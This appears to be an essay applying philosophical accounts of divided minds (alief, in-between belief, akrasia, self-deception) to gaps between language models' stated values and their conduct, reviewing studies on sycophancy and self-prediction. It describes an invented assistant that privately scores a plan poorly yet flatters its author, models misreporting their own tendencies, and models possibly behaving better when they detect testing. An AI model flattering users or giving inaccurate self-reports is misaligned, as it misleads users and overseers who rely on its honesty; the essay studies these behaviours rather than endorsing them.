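# Alief, in-between belief and akrasia as models for split attitudes in AI systems

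## What a divided mind is, and what could be divided in a language model

People sometimes mean what they say and then act as if they thought the opposite. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2010) describes people who sincerely assert, for instance, that all races are intellectually equal, yet tend to act otherwise. Another of Schwitzgebel's examples is Kaipeng, a convinced Stoic who judges that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. "Divided mind" is a loose name for this condition, and philosophers have several competing accounts of it. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce a similar pattern when they state values in the first person and then act in ways that do not fit them. Accounts built for people may not apply to such systems, and much depends on what a language model has that could be divided.

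In an invented example, a user asks an AI assistant what it cares about, and it replies that honesty matters more to it than pleasing people. She then pastes in her business plan and asks for an opinion. The assistant scores the plan 3 out of 10 in reasoning that she does not see, then tells her the plan is excellent.

The reply about honesty is an avowal, a first-person statement of what one believes or values, and the mismatch between it and the praise is a say-do gap. The low score matters because without it the praise might be an honest mistake about a weak plan. The size of such gaps in real models has to be measured, but the praise is realistic. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) found excessive praise in 15.1 percent of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 12.0 percent from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

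Five accounts describe this case differently. If it is a case of alief, the assistant believes that honesty comes first, but an automatic state that links the sight of a hopeful author, a warm feeling and a readiness to compliment still produces the praise. If it is a case of in-between belief, the assistant has some of the dispositions (tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions) of someone who puts honesty first but lacks others, so it is not right to say either that it believes this or that it doesn't. On the fragmented-belief account, a body of information guides the assistant when it answers questions about values or grades a plan, but not when it writes to the plan's author. The case is one of akrasia, or weakness of will, if the assistant judges that candour would be best but freely and intentionally flatters the author anyway. It is one of self-deception if the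 avowal expresses a false and welcome belief about itself, which the assistant holds because of a motive and against its evidence.

### How a language model produces statements and actions

In the strict sense a large language model is a mathematical function. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes it as taking in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and returning a probability for each token that might come next:

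P(next token | all tokens so far)

A function like this generates text only when a program calls it repeatedly. The program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and calls the function again until the reply is complete. A second loop alternates between the user's text and the model's.

The same loop therefore produces both the avowal and the praise, one token at a time. An assistant that only writes text doesn't have separate organs for saying and doing, as a person has a mouth and hands. The avowal counts as an avowal because it is a first-person statement about values, and the praise counts as an action because it carries out a request and affects the person who made it. Assistants that can also run code or fetch web pages act in a more ordinary sense. Since the loop usually draws tokens at random from the distribution, each avowal is a single sample and a rerun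 might give a different answer, so a claim about a model's attitude has to be a claim about what it tends to produce.

The function can take in a sequence only up to a maximum length, called the context window. The window holds the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, including what the model has already written. In the flattery example, the avowal, the score and the praise are all in one window, so the low score was part of the input while the model was writing the praise. If the user had asked about honesty in a separate conversation, the avowal could not have influenced the praise unless the product copied notes between conversations. The avowal and the praise would have had only the model's parameters in common, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model.

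Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developers adjust the parameters until the function is good at predicting how books, articles, code, forum threads and other documents continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting a story well requires modelling what its characters believe and want, and they argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters. The resulting "base model" can already act as a crude assistant. An earlier paper by Shanahan, *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), describes how a hidden prefix can introduce a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent, which the model then continues. When a base model makes an avowal or gives a compliment, it is producing a likely line for such a character. The avowal and the compliment need to be consistent only to the extent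 that characters in the training text usually are.

A self-description can come from stories alone. Marks and colleagues wrote the first few words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about not revealing a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock theme in writing about AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that any later training had encouraged that aim. Because the prompt was leading, the test is weak evidence of how Claude describes itself unprompted, but it shows that a self-description can have a source unrelated to the system's conduct.

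Post-training uses examples and rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Developers reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and discourage harmful or inaccurate ones. Marks and colleagues think this refines one of the model's many characters, the Assistant. It is a further question whether the character, the conversation or the network would be the thing divided. Both halves of the flattery example could come from post-training. Rewards for endorsing honesty would make the model more likely to say it values honesty, and rewards from raters who enjoy compliments would make it more likely to praise. The procedure doesn't guarantee that changing one behavior will change the other.

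Training a model on descriptions of an assistant can sometimes change how the assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown it doing so. A developer who trains a model on text about its honesty may therefore get some honest behavior along with the claims of honesty.

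Post-training also doesn't always push towards flattery. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version thanked the user before mentioning its limitations, while the post-trained version replied that the praise was inaccurate and made it uncomfortable. This is a single prompt, and it concerns praise that the model receives rather than gives.

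Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and it is where the score of 3 out of 10 appears. It consists of ordinary tokens generated in the same loop as the reply, which stay in the context window and can influence what follows. It may contain both an avowal ("I should be candid") and a plan of action ("she will want encouragement"). The score is not necessarily the assistant's real verdict, even though the author of the plan being scored was not meant to read it. Training shapes the chain of thought too, and the reply may depend on computation that the chain of thought does not mention.

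### Internal states, probes and steering

Between input and output, the network computes a long list of numbers for each token and revises it at each of several dozen layers. These lists are the network's internal states. At each layer, one component brings in information from earlier tokens, another processes the result, and both add their output to the list. If an avowal or an action has a cause inside the model that does not appear in any text, these states are the place to look for it.

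A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from internal states. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used one of the simplest. They collected internal states from responses that showed some behaviour and from responses that did not, and subtracted one average from the other:

*w* = mean(*h* with the behaviour) − mean(*h* without it)

Here *h* is an internal state, and *w* is a direction in the space of such states. The dot product of a new state with *w* gives a score for how strongly the behaviour is present. To steer the model, the experimenter uses the same direction, replacing *h* with *h* + α*w* while the model is running. A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less.

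The experiment used short arithmetic problems and simple facts. A user made a true or false claim, and the model's response agreed or disagreed, with or without added praise. In Qwen3-30B, an open model, praise had its own detectable direction in the model's activations by the eighth layer. The representations of agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones looked nearly alike in the early layers and separated only around the twentieth. Steering towards praise made the model flatter more but left its rate of agreement almost unchanged. The same pattern held in two smaller models.

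So praise can vary while a model's answer to the question stays the same, which is roughly what the flattery example requires. But the evidence doesn't cover the example itself. Vennemeyer and colleagues added the praise to the responses and did not separate deserved from undeserved praise, and an arithmetic answer is much simpler than a judgment of a business plan.

Steering can also change the preferences a model states. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to compute an Elo rating for each activity. When they added a direction for "blissful" to the model's internal states at the words naming an activity, its rating rose by 212 points on average, and when they added one for "hostile", it fell by 303. The preferences a model reports therefore depend on internal states that an experimenter can change without altering the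 prompt.

### Belief and value

Most of the five accounts began as accounts of belief, while the assistant's avowal concerns a value. Beliefs and values differ in what counts as getting them right. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start from the idea that belief aims at truth. Someone who believes she is head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken if she is not, while merely imagining it involves no mistake.

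Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model probably has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. Pretraining selects those states for matching text, so a false representation that predicts text well meets the standard. Post-training can change the standard if it rewards truthful answers, and internal states may then become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit a weakness here, since human raters reward what they take to be true, which may differ from what is true.

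They also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a proposition *p*. Ask whether *p* is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting and of all the ways of dissenting, and take

credence in *p* = assent / (assent + dissent)

If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "yes", 0.2 to "no" and the rest to evasions, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The same calculation could be applied to the question of whether honesty matters more than pleasing people. But Hofweber and colleagues limit the measure to revealed belief, and it fails for a model that can lie. It also measures only what the model says about honesty, not the praise it gives.

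Valuing something takes more than a belief about it. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, gives the example of valuing one's marriage, which includes saying that one values it, working through tensions without resentment, making career sacrifices and feeling alarm when one's spouse seems to drift away. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a paper on whether language models have anything like pleasant or unpleasant states, makes a related distinction between desires or preferences, which encode goals that a system is motivated to reach, and beliefs about what is valuable. A model might have either without the other.

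An avowed value, then, involves a belief about what matters and a tendency to act on it, so the accounts of divided belief and action can be applied to values too. Alief and fragmentation apply to the belief that honesty matters most, which may fail to guide action just as Kaipeng's belief about death does. Schwitzgebel extends his dispositional approach to attitudes of every kind, so it already covers in-between cases of valuing. Akrasia already concerns action, since it is a conflict between what an agent judges best and what the agent does. Self-deception applies to a further belief, which is about oneself. The assistant also asserted that honesty matters more *to it*, and that can be false even if honesty does matter more.

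### Which evidence shows the attitude

All this assumes that the avowal expresses an attitude. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), which asks whether an AI agent can keep a belief that it judges unjustified, warns that an assertion need not express a belief. On its account, a state is a belief if the agent uses it as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and lets it guide its actions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also includes use among its criteria for belief-like internal states, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. Shanahan is more cautious about the word "belief", which he ties to behaviour in a shared world. He finds it misplaced for a language model on its own, but increasingly apt as a system gains senses and ways of acting.

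There is also some evidence that talk of beliefs is useful for highly capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from each model's outputs, and concluded that it predicted these models' responses to new prompts well enough to make such talk useful. A say-do gap could undermine this kind of prediction, because a number inferred only from what a model says might wrongly predict what it does.

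The accounts disagree about whether the model's statement, its action, both or neither shows its attitude. Schwitzgebel sorts philosophers' views of human cases in a similar way, and includes the view that the attitude itself changes. Rowbottom defends that view in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, arguing that a person's confidence that death is not bad may drop when death is near. In the flattery example, if the assistant has an alief, its statement is the guide to what it believes, and the praise comes from something else. If it is deceiving itself, the praise is better evidence than the statement. If its beliefs are fragmented, both are evidence, each for the situation in which it occurs. If it is akratic, the statement shows what it judges best and the praise shows what it intends. If it has an in-between belief, neither is enough, and a correct description has to specify the conditions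 under which it is candid and those under which it flatters.

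## How far models' conduct departs from the values they state

The assistant that claimed to value honesty and then flattered the writer of a weak business plan was a made-up example. To measure how often real models do something similar, a researcher needs a statement of values and an action from the same model, and a rule for deciding whether the two are consistent. Researchers have chosen all three very differently, and the size of the gap they find depends heavily on those choices.

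### Stated values and chosen actions

The most direct design asks a model whether it agrees with a value, then has it choose between an action that expresses the value and one that rejects it. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They placed each of 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values in 132 scenarios, for a total of 7,392 cases per model. Each scenario paired one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work, religion or health.

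The models' choices conflicted with their stated values in 14 percent (GPT-4o) to 19 percent (GPT-3.5-turbo) of cases. When Claude Sonnet 4's choices conflicted, it had usually endorsed a value and then picked the action that went against it (903 cases, compared with 203 of the reverse). GPT-3.5-turbo had nearly always rejected a value and then picked the action that expressed it (1,385 cases, compared with 36 of the reverse).

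Shen and colleagues regard these gaps as substantial, and their main measure makes them look larger than the raw percentages do. It is an F1 score, which in this design comes to

F1 = 2*b* / (2*b* + *m*)

where *b* is the number of cases in which the model went against the value both times and *m* is the number of mismatches. A perfect match would give 1, and the models averaged between 0.18 and 0.56. The formula leaves out every case in which the model favoured the value both times, and those are the majority. Suppose a model favours the value in 80 percent of its statements and 80 percent of its choices, with no connection between them. It would contradict itself in 32 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). A rate of 14 to 19 percent is a good deal better than that.

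Some of the remaining conflicts may come from the test items. A language model wrote the actions, and annotators with the relevant cultural backgrounds judged that 88 percent of a sample of 90 correctly expressed the intended stance. The models also just chose between descriptions of actions, which is conduct only in a limited sense.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour in tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 post-trained models two questionnaires designed for people, one on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In another, they answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary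 opinion. Other tasks compared their confidence with their accuracy and measured social bias indirectly. Each condition had 27 runs across three system prompts and three randomness settings.

Only about 24 percent of the links between models' self-reported traits and their behavior on tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. But matching the human pattern is a weak test of consistency. A model that calls itself outgoing and then plays a card game cautiously hasn't contradicted itself, even though extraverted people tend to take more risks.

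In a second, more telling experiment, Han and colleagues used three styles of prompt to instruct the models to be agreeable, then tested whether this changed their questionnaire answers and their responses to the dilemmas. Self-reported agreeableness strongly predicted whether a model had received the instruction (regression coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4), but giving way to the user barely predicted it (−0.05 to 0.32). An instruction can therefore greatly change how a model describes itself with little effect on related behaviour.

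Both papers tested models that developers have since replaced. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used nine public evaluations of conduct such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaching policy. For each condition in an evaluation, the model predicted how often it would behave in a given way, and Blandfort and Pawar compared the prediction with the measured rate. In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, the conditions were exam subjects, and the model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when the user objected. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0 percent for every subject.

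The average correlation between what models predicted they would do and what they did was 0.04, or almost none. It rose only to 0.09 when the situation was presented as a conflict between values the model had stated, and to 0.24 when the model saw the exact test questions. Most of these answers are predictions, so they are evidence about stated values only to the extent that "I would not cave in" also expresses a value.

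Records of agents (models that use tools over many steps) show a similar gap. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) extracted six behavioural traits from 345,667 such records of 80 models, including how much an agent plans and how energetic its language is. The traits' correlations with the models' own Big Five personality scores averaged 0.11, ignoring sign. Extraversion and energy, the pair most expected to match, correlated at 0.07. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 86 everyday tasks. When asked about 23 working habits, such as when they put questions to the user, the models correctly named their most common behaviour for roughly half. Both studies concern personality traits or working habits, so their results bear on values only indirectly.

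People also fall short of their stated values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten language models and a group of human participants the same value questionnaire and decision scenarios, and reported only limited agreement between declared and enacted values in both groups. A gap between a model's stated values and its conduct therefore does not by itself show that the model differs from a person.

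### Whether the gap shrinks in stronger models

Han and colleagues found some sign of improvement with size. The smaller LLaMA and Qwen models matched the human pattern 43 to 50 percent of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent, GPT-4o 68 percent and Qwen3-235B 82 percent. Only the last figure was clearly above chance. In the data from Shen and colleagues, whether the larger model did better depends on the measure, since GPT-4o had fewer mismatches than the smaller GPT-4o-mini but a lower F1 score.

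Blandfort and Pawar did not detect a closer match between self-reports and conduct in frontier models than in smaller ones. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, the correlation was only 0.02 higher for frontier models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest gain is still possible. Their method may also miss consistency in models whose conduct doesn't vary across conditions. If a model reports that it would never misuse a tool, and never does, its conduct matches its self-report, but a correlation can't show this. Several frontier models behaved almost uniformly on the agentic evaluations, and Blandfort and Pawar excluded those results. They also caution that a model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

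Little evidence so far supports either the claim that stronger models follow their stated values more closely or the claim that they never will.

### How much depends on wording

The answers a question allows can change the result more than the choice of model does. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of 16 values for each of 24 models, one based on abstract questions about which of two values matters more and the other on the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When both the questions and the dilemmas forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B correlated at about 0.2. When the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" or "depends", the correlation rose to about 0.7, because weak preferences no longer counted towards the stated ranking. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation for many models fell to zero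 or below, because the models declined to take sides so often that few choices remained to rank.

Whether the gap appeared to shrink with capability also depended on which of the three set-ups was used. Among 16 models with scores on a general capability index, more capable models were more consistent when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.58). The other two set-ups gave correlations of −0.20 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero.

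Changes in phrasing have less predictable effects. A small test in 2026 gave 14 models 26 rewordings of each of seven prompts and scored the replies for honesty, attempts to persuade, or sycophancy. Most rewordings had no consistent effect across models. On the sycophancy prompts, however, nearly every model's score varied more between rewordings than between repeats of the original, and presenting the request as hypothetical tended to raise sycophancy. The test used only two or three base prompts for each measure and four runs of each rewording, too few to establish how large such effects usually are. Still, the results show how someone who measures conduct with a single prompt might mistake an effect of its wording for a gap between what a model says and what it does.

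Shen and colleagues asked each question in eight versions, varying the wording, the order and the answer format, and on average 89 to 98 percent of a model's answers agreed with its most common one. The mismatches they found between models' stated values and conduct therefore do not come mainly from how the questions were phrased.

### Plainer explanations

A mismatch can arise in several ways that involve no split attitude. The simplest is random variation, since a model that samples its words will sometimes contradict itself. Blandfort and Pawar excluded pairings of model and evaluation in which the measured rates were too noisy for even a perfect forecaster to rank the conditions. For the remaining pairings, they estimated the highest correlation that the noise would allow. Even when the model was shown the exact questions, the typical model's forecasts reached only 27 percent of that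 maximum.

Stated preferences can also be very stable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to each of seven models' pairwise choices, in four domains such as religion and public policy, and used it to predict choices left out of the fitting. On average, 94.4 percent of the predictions were correct. Randomness in what models like these say they prefer can't explain much of the gap between their stated values and their conduct, though their conduct might still be erratic.

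Sometimes the two prompts test different things. Shen and colleagues highlight one mismatch over "social power", which their list defines as control over others and dominance. A model disagreed with this value in the context of work in India, then chose an action in which someone makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and holds people to deadlines. Many managers who dislike dominance do the same. In another of their examples, a model endorsed loyalty but preferred criticising members of its religious group to supporting them "in every instance". Loyalty hardly requires supporting them every time. The frequent answer "depends" in the work of Mahajan and colleagues has a similar explanation, because an abstract ranking of values doesn't settle what to do in a particular dilemma.

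A model may also be playing a role. The prompts in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* begin with phrases such as "Suppose you are from the United States", so the statement and the choice may both express the model's picture of an American. If that picture is vague or stereotyped, the two may conflict, but the inconsistency belongs to the imagined person. In *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, Nottingham objects to a more extreme case, a prompt by Gu and colleagues that tells the model it is Peter, an attractive man with an income of $80,000. The choices a model makes as Peter are poor evidence about the assistant's values when it isn't playing him.

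Insincerity would explain a gap if the model estimated its conduct accurately but reported something more flattering. Blandfort and Pawar found a pattern that could suggest this. On an evaluation of misuse under pressure, the model almost always gave denials when asked about itself, but its answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" varied and tracked its own conduct better. Over the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 0.15 lower than a generic agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

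A further check, however, did not support deliberate concealment as an explanation. Blandfort and Pawar used a list experiment, a survey method in which respondents say only how many statements on a list are true, not which ones. People sometimes reveal embarrassing facts this way, but the models' answers became no more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their tests can't fully separate misreporting from ignorance, and a habit of favourable self-description, learned in training, would also fit the data.

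A better-supported explanation is that models don't know how they themselves behave. If a model had special knowledge of itself, its forecasts should match its own conduct better than that of other models, but they correlated at 0.27 with its own conduct and 0.25 with that of others. Giving a model its own behavioural record improved its forecasts, but Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, predicted the model's behaviour better than the model did. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn how AI assistants behave from text about them, and that nothing in training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. The errors in *AgentHabit* also fit this explanation, since a model would gain little by concealing when it asks clarifying questions.

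Ignorance of one's own behaviour explains a false prediction about it more easily than it explains a broken commitment. Someone who values punctuality may not realise that she is usually late, and learning the truth would give her a reason to change. Her ignorance explains why she says "I'm always on time", but not why she is late. Similarly, an assistant may say that honesty matters more to it than pleasing people, yet still flatter them. If it is only repeating what assistants are like in general, it may have no attitude that conflicts with the flattery. If the statement does express a value, we still need to explain why that value has so little effect.

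### What is left to explain

None of these studies excludes all five explanations. A convincing case would need a model that states the same value when the question is repeated or reworded, speaks as the ordinary assistant, faces a situation that plainly falls under the value, and has the relevant information, yet still acts against the value. The evidence so far is piecemeal, but it suggests that a model can have stable preferences and adequate information without either one determining what it does.

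*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* takes its title from the first possibility, that a model ranks outcomes consistently but the ranking fails to motivate it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bears on the second. It found that agents moving through simple grid worlds often represented task-relevant information internally more reliably than their behaviour reflected it, so some of their failures seem to arise in using the information to act. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that, in mid-size open models, the internal directions that shift what a model says about its appetite for risk are nearly perpendicular to those that shift the risks it takes. Steering built from descriptions of a risk-taking character changed the models' self-reports but almost never their behaviour.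 In models like these, what a model says about its conduct can match what it does without either causing the other.

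## Alief: automatic reactions that run against belief

A model may keep stating a value and still act against it, even when it has all the information it needs. Perhaps the statement expresses a real belief and the action has another source. In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Gendler (2007) named one such source of action in people "alief".

Gendler's first example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Nobody would step onto it without believing it would hold. Yet one visitor clung to the glass wall with one hand and a security guard with the other, and did not dare move to the middle. In her view, people on the Skywalk believe it is safe but alieve something very different: "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

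In another example, the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues gave people a square of good chocolate fudge, then offered them two more pieces, one shaped like a disc and the other like dog faeces. The participants knew that all the fudge was the same, but they were strikingly reluctant to eat the piece that looked like faeces.

Gendler rejects several simpler explanations of these reactions. People who hesitate to eat fudge shaped like dog feces readily say that it is harmless, so they aren't deceiving others or themselves. Uncertainty doesn't explain the reactions either, because someone who shrieks at a monster in a film isn't relieved afterwards that it stayed on the screen. Forgetting also fails as an explanation, because Gendler once searched her bag for her wallet, to put away cash she had borrowed from a friend, while she was telling him that she had left the wallet at home.

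### Three linked parts and eight marks

A typical alief has three parts: a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Past experience or evolution has linked them, so they tend to occur together. In the fudge case, they are the look of dog faeces, disgust and an impulse to refuse. The impulse makes refusal more likely, but the person may still eat the fudge. In *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), Gendler describes an alief more briefly as an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way.

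She lists eight marks of alief. It is associative, automatic, affect-laden (it involves feeling) and action-generating (it readies behaviour directly). It is arational, so it can't be judged reasonable or unreasonable as a belief can, and agnostic, in that a person can have it without accepting its content as true. Humans share it with other animals. It is also antecedent to states such as belief, both in a child's development and in the order of concepts.

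### Why alief is not belief, imagining or desire

A belief should change when the evidence does. Someone who learns that a bridge is safe stops believing that it is dangerous, but she may still shudder at it. Gendler argues that the shudder isn't leftover doubt by considering what happens when more is at stake. The philosopher H. H. Price had described people who avoid walking under ladders until they are about to miss a train, and then walk under one without unease. He called their attitude a half-belief. Gendler imagines that her child is in danger on the far side of a chasm that only a glass bridge crosses. She thinks she would cross, completely certain that the bridge would hold, but would still hesitate.

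Gendler argues that alief also differs from imagining, even though people can imagine what they know to be false. Her evidence is another of Rozin's experiments, in which participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then label one "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened with sugar from the second bottle. That label prompts people to imagine an absence of poison, so imagining can hardly explain the reluctance. The word "cyanide" seems to have set off the reaction despite the "not". Two phrases that a person knows to be equivalent can therefore produce different aliefs. Aliefs also depend on associations that people can't simply decide to have, whereas they can imagine almost anything at will.

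Gendler says less about desire. On the usual view, a belief leads to action only when combined with a desire. Someone eats the fudge because she believes it is fudge and wants some. An alief already contains a readiness to act, so it can lead to action without a desire. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, argues that if other animals have aliefs but no beliefs, as the theory seems to imply, it is hard to explain why a hungry animal goes after hidden food and a full one doesn't. Hunger and fullness might produce different aliefs, but then the theory needs a great many of them. If aliefs instead interact with desires, they are less different from beliefs than they seemed.

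### Whether alief is a distinct state

In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum (2013) presents a dilemma about what an alief contains. If it can contain a complete proposition, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", it is hard to tell from a belief, because beliefs also bring feelings and impulses. Anyone who believes there is a tiger in her bed will be afraid and ready to run. If an alief contains only a string of associated ideas, such as cyanide, danger, avoid, Mandelbaum argues that it can't explain what Rozin's participants did.

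One reason is that the participants avoided the drink from a particular bottle, rather than the window or the experimenter, and a string of ideas does not specify what to avoid. Mandelbaum contrasts this with an experiment in which holding a cup of warm coffee reportedly made people friendlier in general, rather than friendlier towards the cup. Another reason is that people appear to draw inferences from these states. Fans will pay a lot for a garment that a celebrity has worn, but far less if someone has washed it since. They seem to reason that washing removes whatever the celebrity left behind, and reasoning needs propositions as premises. Mandelbaum suspects that ordinary unconscious beliefs explain this behavior, even though this means that people often hold contradictory beliefs.

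A defender of alief could reply that its content has a little structure, enough to attach "danger" to "that bottle" but not enough for general reasoning. This would explain why people avoid the right bottle, but it helps less with the washed garment. Mandelbaum suggests a more promising defence, which is to show that some states with propositional content resist evidence and change only through something like the slow fading of a habit. Such states would differ from beliefs in how they change, whatever their content.

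Nagel doubts that automatic reactions resist evidence. She cites an experiment by Olson and Fazio in which experience changed people's implicit attitudes, which psychologists infer from indirect measures such as the Implicit Association Test. White American participants watched a long stream of images and words in which Black faces often appeared with positive items and White faces with negative ones. They didn't notice the pattern, but on a later priming test they no longer showed the usual bias against Black faces. The effect lasted at least two days, though their answers to questionnaires about race stayed the same.

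Explicit attitudes can shift for bad reasons. In a classic experiment, people paid one dollar to tell someone that a tedious task was fun later rated the task more highly than people paid twenty. Nagel reports that when Gawronski and Strack used a similar design, low payment changed explicit attitudes but not implicit ones. These results weaken the claim that beliefs follow the evidence and aliefs don't. But they support a more modest distinction, since repeated pairings changed implicit attitudes and pressure to be consistent changed explicit ones. This distinction is more useful for language models because an experimenter can vary both the pairings and the pressure.

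Nagel also asks why the three parts deserve a single name. On the Skywalk, seeing the drop causes anxiety, and the anxiety causes hesitation. This looks like an explanation in terms of separate states, each causing the next. Nagel notes that Gendler accepts such explanations as well as her own. A single name is useful if the parts are hard to separate, so that a person can't easily see the drop without feeling afraid.

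### From a cue to a compliment

Suppose a user writes, "I've put two years into this plan and I'm so excited to share it." This cue makes a warm opening more probable, because encouragement often follows such words in the letters, stories and forum threads the model learned from in pretraining. Post-training has taught the model to say that honesty matters more than pleasing people, but the user hasn't asked about values, so little in her message prompts that statement. The model begins with "What a fantastic plan", and since each new token tends to fit what precedes it, the rest of the reply continues in the same tone.

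Only part of this hypothesis has support. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered models towards praise, the models flattered users more but agreed with their claims about as often as before. We would expect this if a readiness to compliment operated separately from a model's view of the facts. The result doesn't show where the readiness came from. Raters who enjoy compliments could have created it during post-training. An alief can be innate or habitual, so the theory doesn't depend on which stage of training was responsible, but a developer who wanted to remove the habit would need to know.

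Of the eight marks of alief, "action-generating" has the closest counterpart in a language model. A raised probability of a compliment is a readiness to give one, but the program may still draw a different token, just as a person may feel an impulse to refuse the fudge and eat it anyway. "Antecedent" fits roughly, since pretraining comes before post-training. But a base model can already produce avowals when it plays a character, so a model's habit of praising people is not necessarily older than its habit of claiming to be honest.

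The terms "associative" and "automatic" apply too easily to AI models. A model learns to state beliefs much as it learns to give compliments, from regularities in text and reward, and it produces both through the same process. If everything a model does is associative and automatic, these terms can't distinguish its aliefs from its beliefs. They might if written reasoning were a more deliberate process, but whether networks have two kinds of process is a separate question.

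If the praise is arational, it should depend little on how bad the plan is or on the low score the model has just given it. If it is agnostic, the cue should work even when the user negates it, as the word "cyanide" did on the label. A user who writes "this is not my life's work, and you won't hurt my feelings" might then get more flattery than one who only pastes in the plan. Another mark of alief, that humans share it with other animals, has no counterpart in a language model.

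The remaining component of alief is feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues' steering with "blissful" and "hostile" directions suggests that a network can represent an emotion in a way that influences choice somewhat as a feeling would, whether or not the model feels anything. But in an alief, the feeling pulls a person's behaviour away from what she says, whereas this steering changed the model's stated preferences. The evidence for alief would be better if steering with a direction for warmth towards the user made the model flatter more while it still said that honesty came first.

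### What happens when a model learns only reactions

If a model's aliefs were separate from its beliefs, training that changed its immediate reactions should leave its general statements about itself mostly unchanged. Olson and Fazio found roughly this pattern in people. Wu, Li and colleagues reported a different result for ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026).

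They started from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a person's core belief about themselves shapes their immediate thoughts, rules for living, ways of coping, memories and explanations of events. They used six such beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, they trained a small add-on to each model on about 340 short replies to everyday events, written from the point of view of someone with that belief. The prompts asked for immediate reactions ("What went through your mind?"), and the replies almost never named the belief.

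Wu and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire with 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. On the five kinds of question that the training had not covered, the models chose the trained belief for 31 to 41 percent of items on average, up from 16.7 percent. Outright statements of the core belief rose by 19 to 32 percentage points, among the largest shifts. In seven of the ten models, they shifted at least as much as the immediate reactions, the only kind of answer the training had targeted. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not have this effect, and a general shift towards gloom or cheerfulness explained only part of it.

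The training also affected other tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer, models trained on an "incapable" person's reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on a "capable" person's.

These results count against a sharp boundary between alief and belief in models, because the models' habitual reactions and their statements about themselves changed together. Wu and colleagues found that a single internal direction, estimated from the immediate reactions alone, reproduced 30 to 60 percent of the wider shift at its strongest. But there are three reasons not to conclude that models can't have aliefs.

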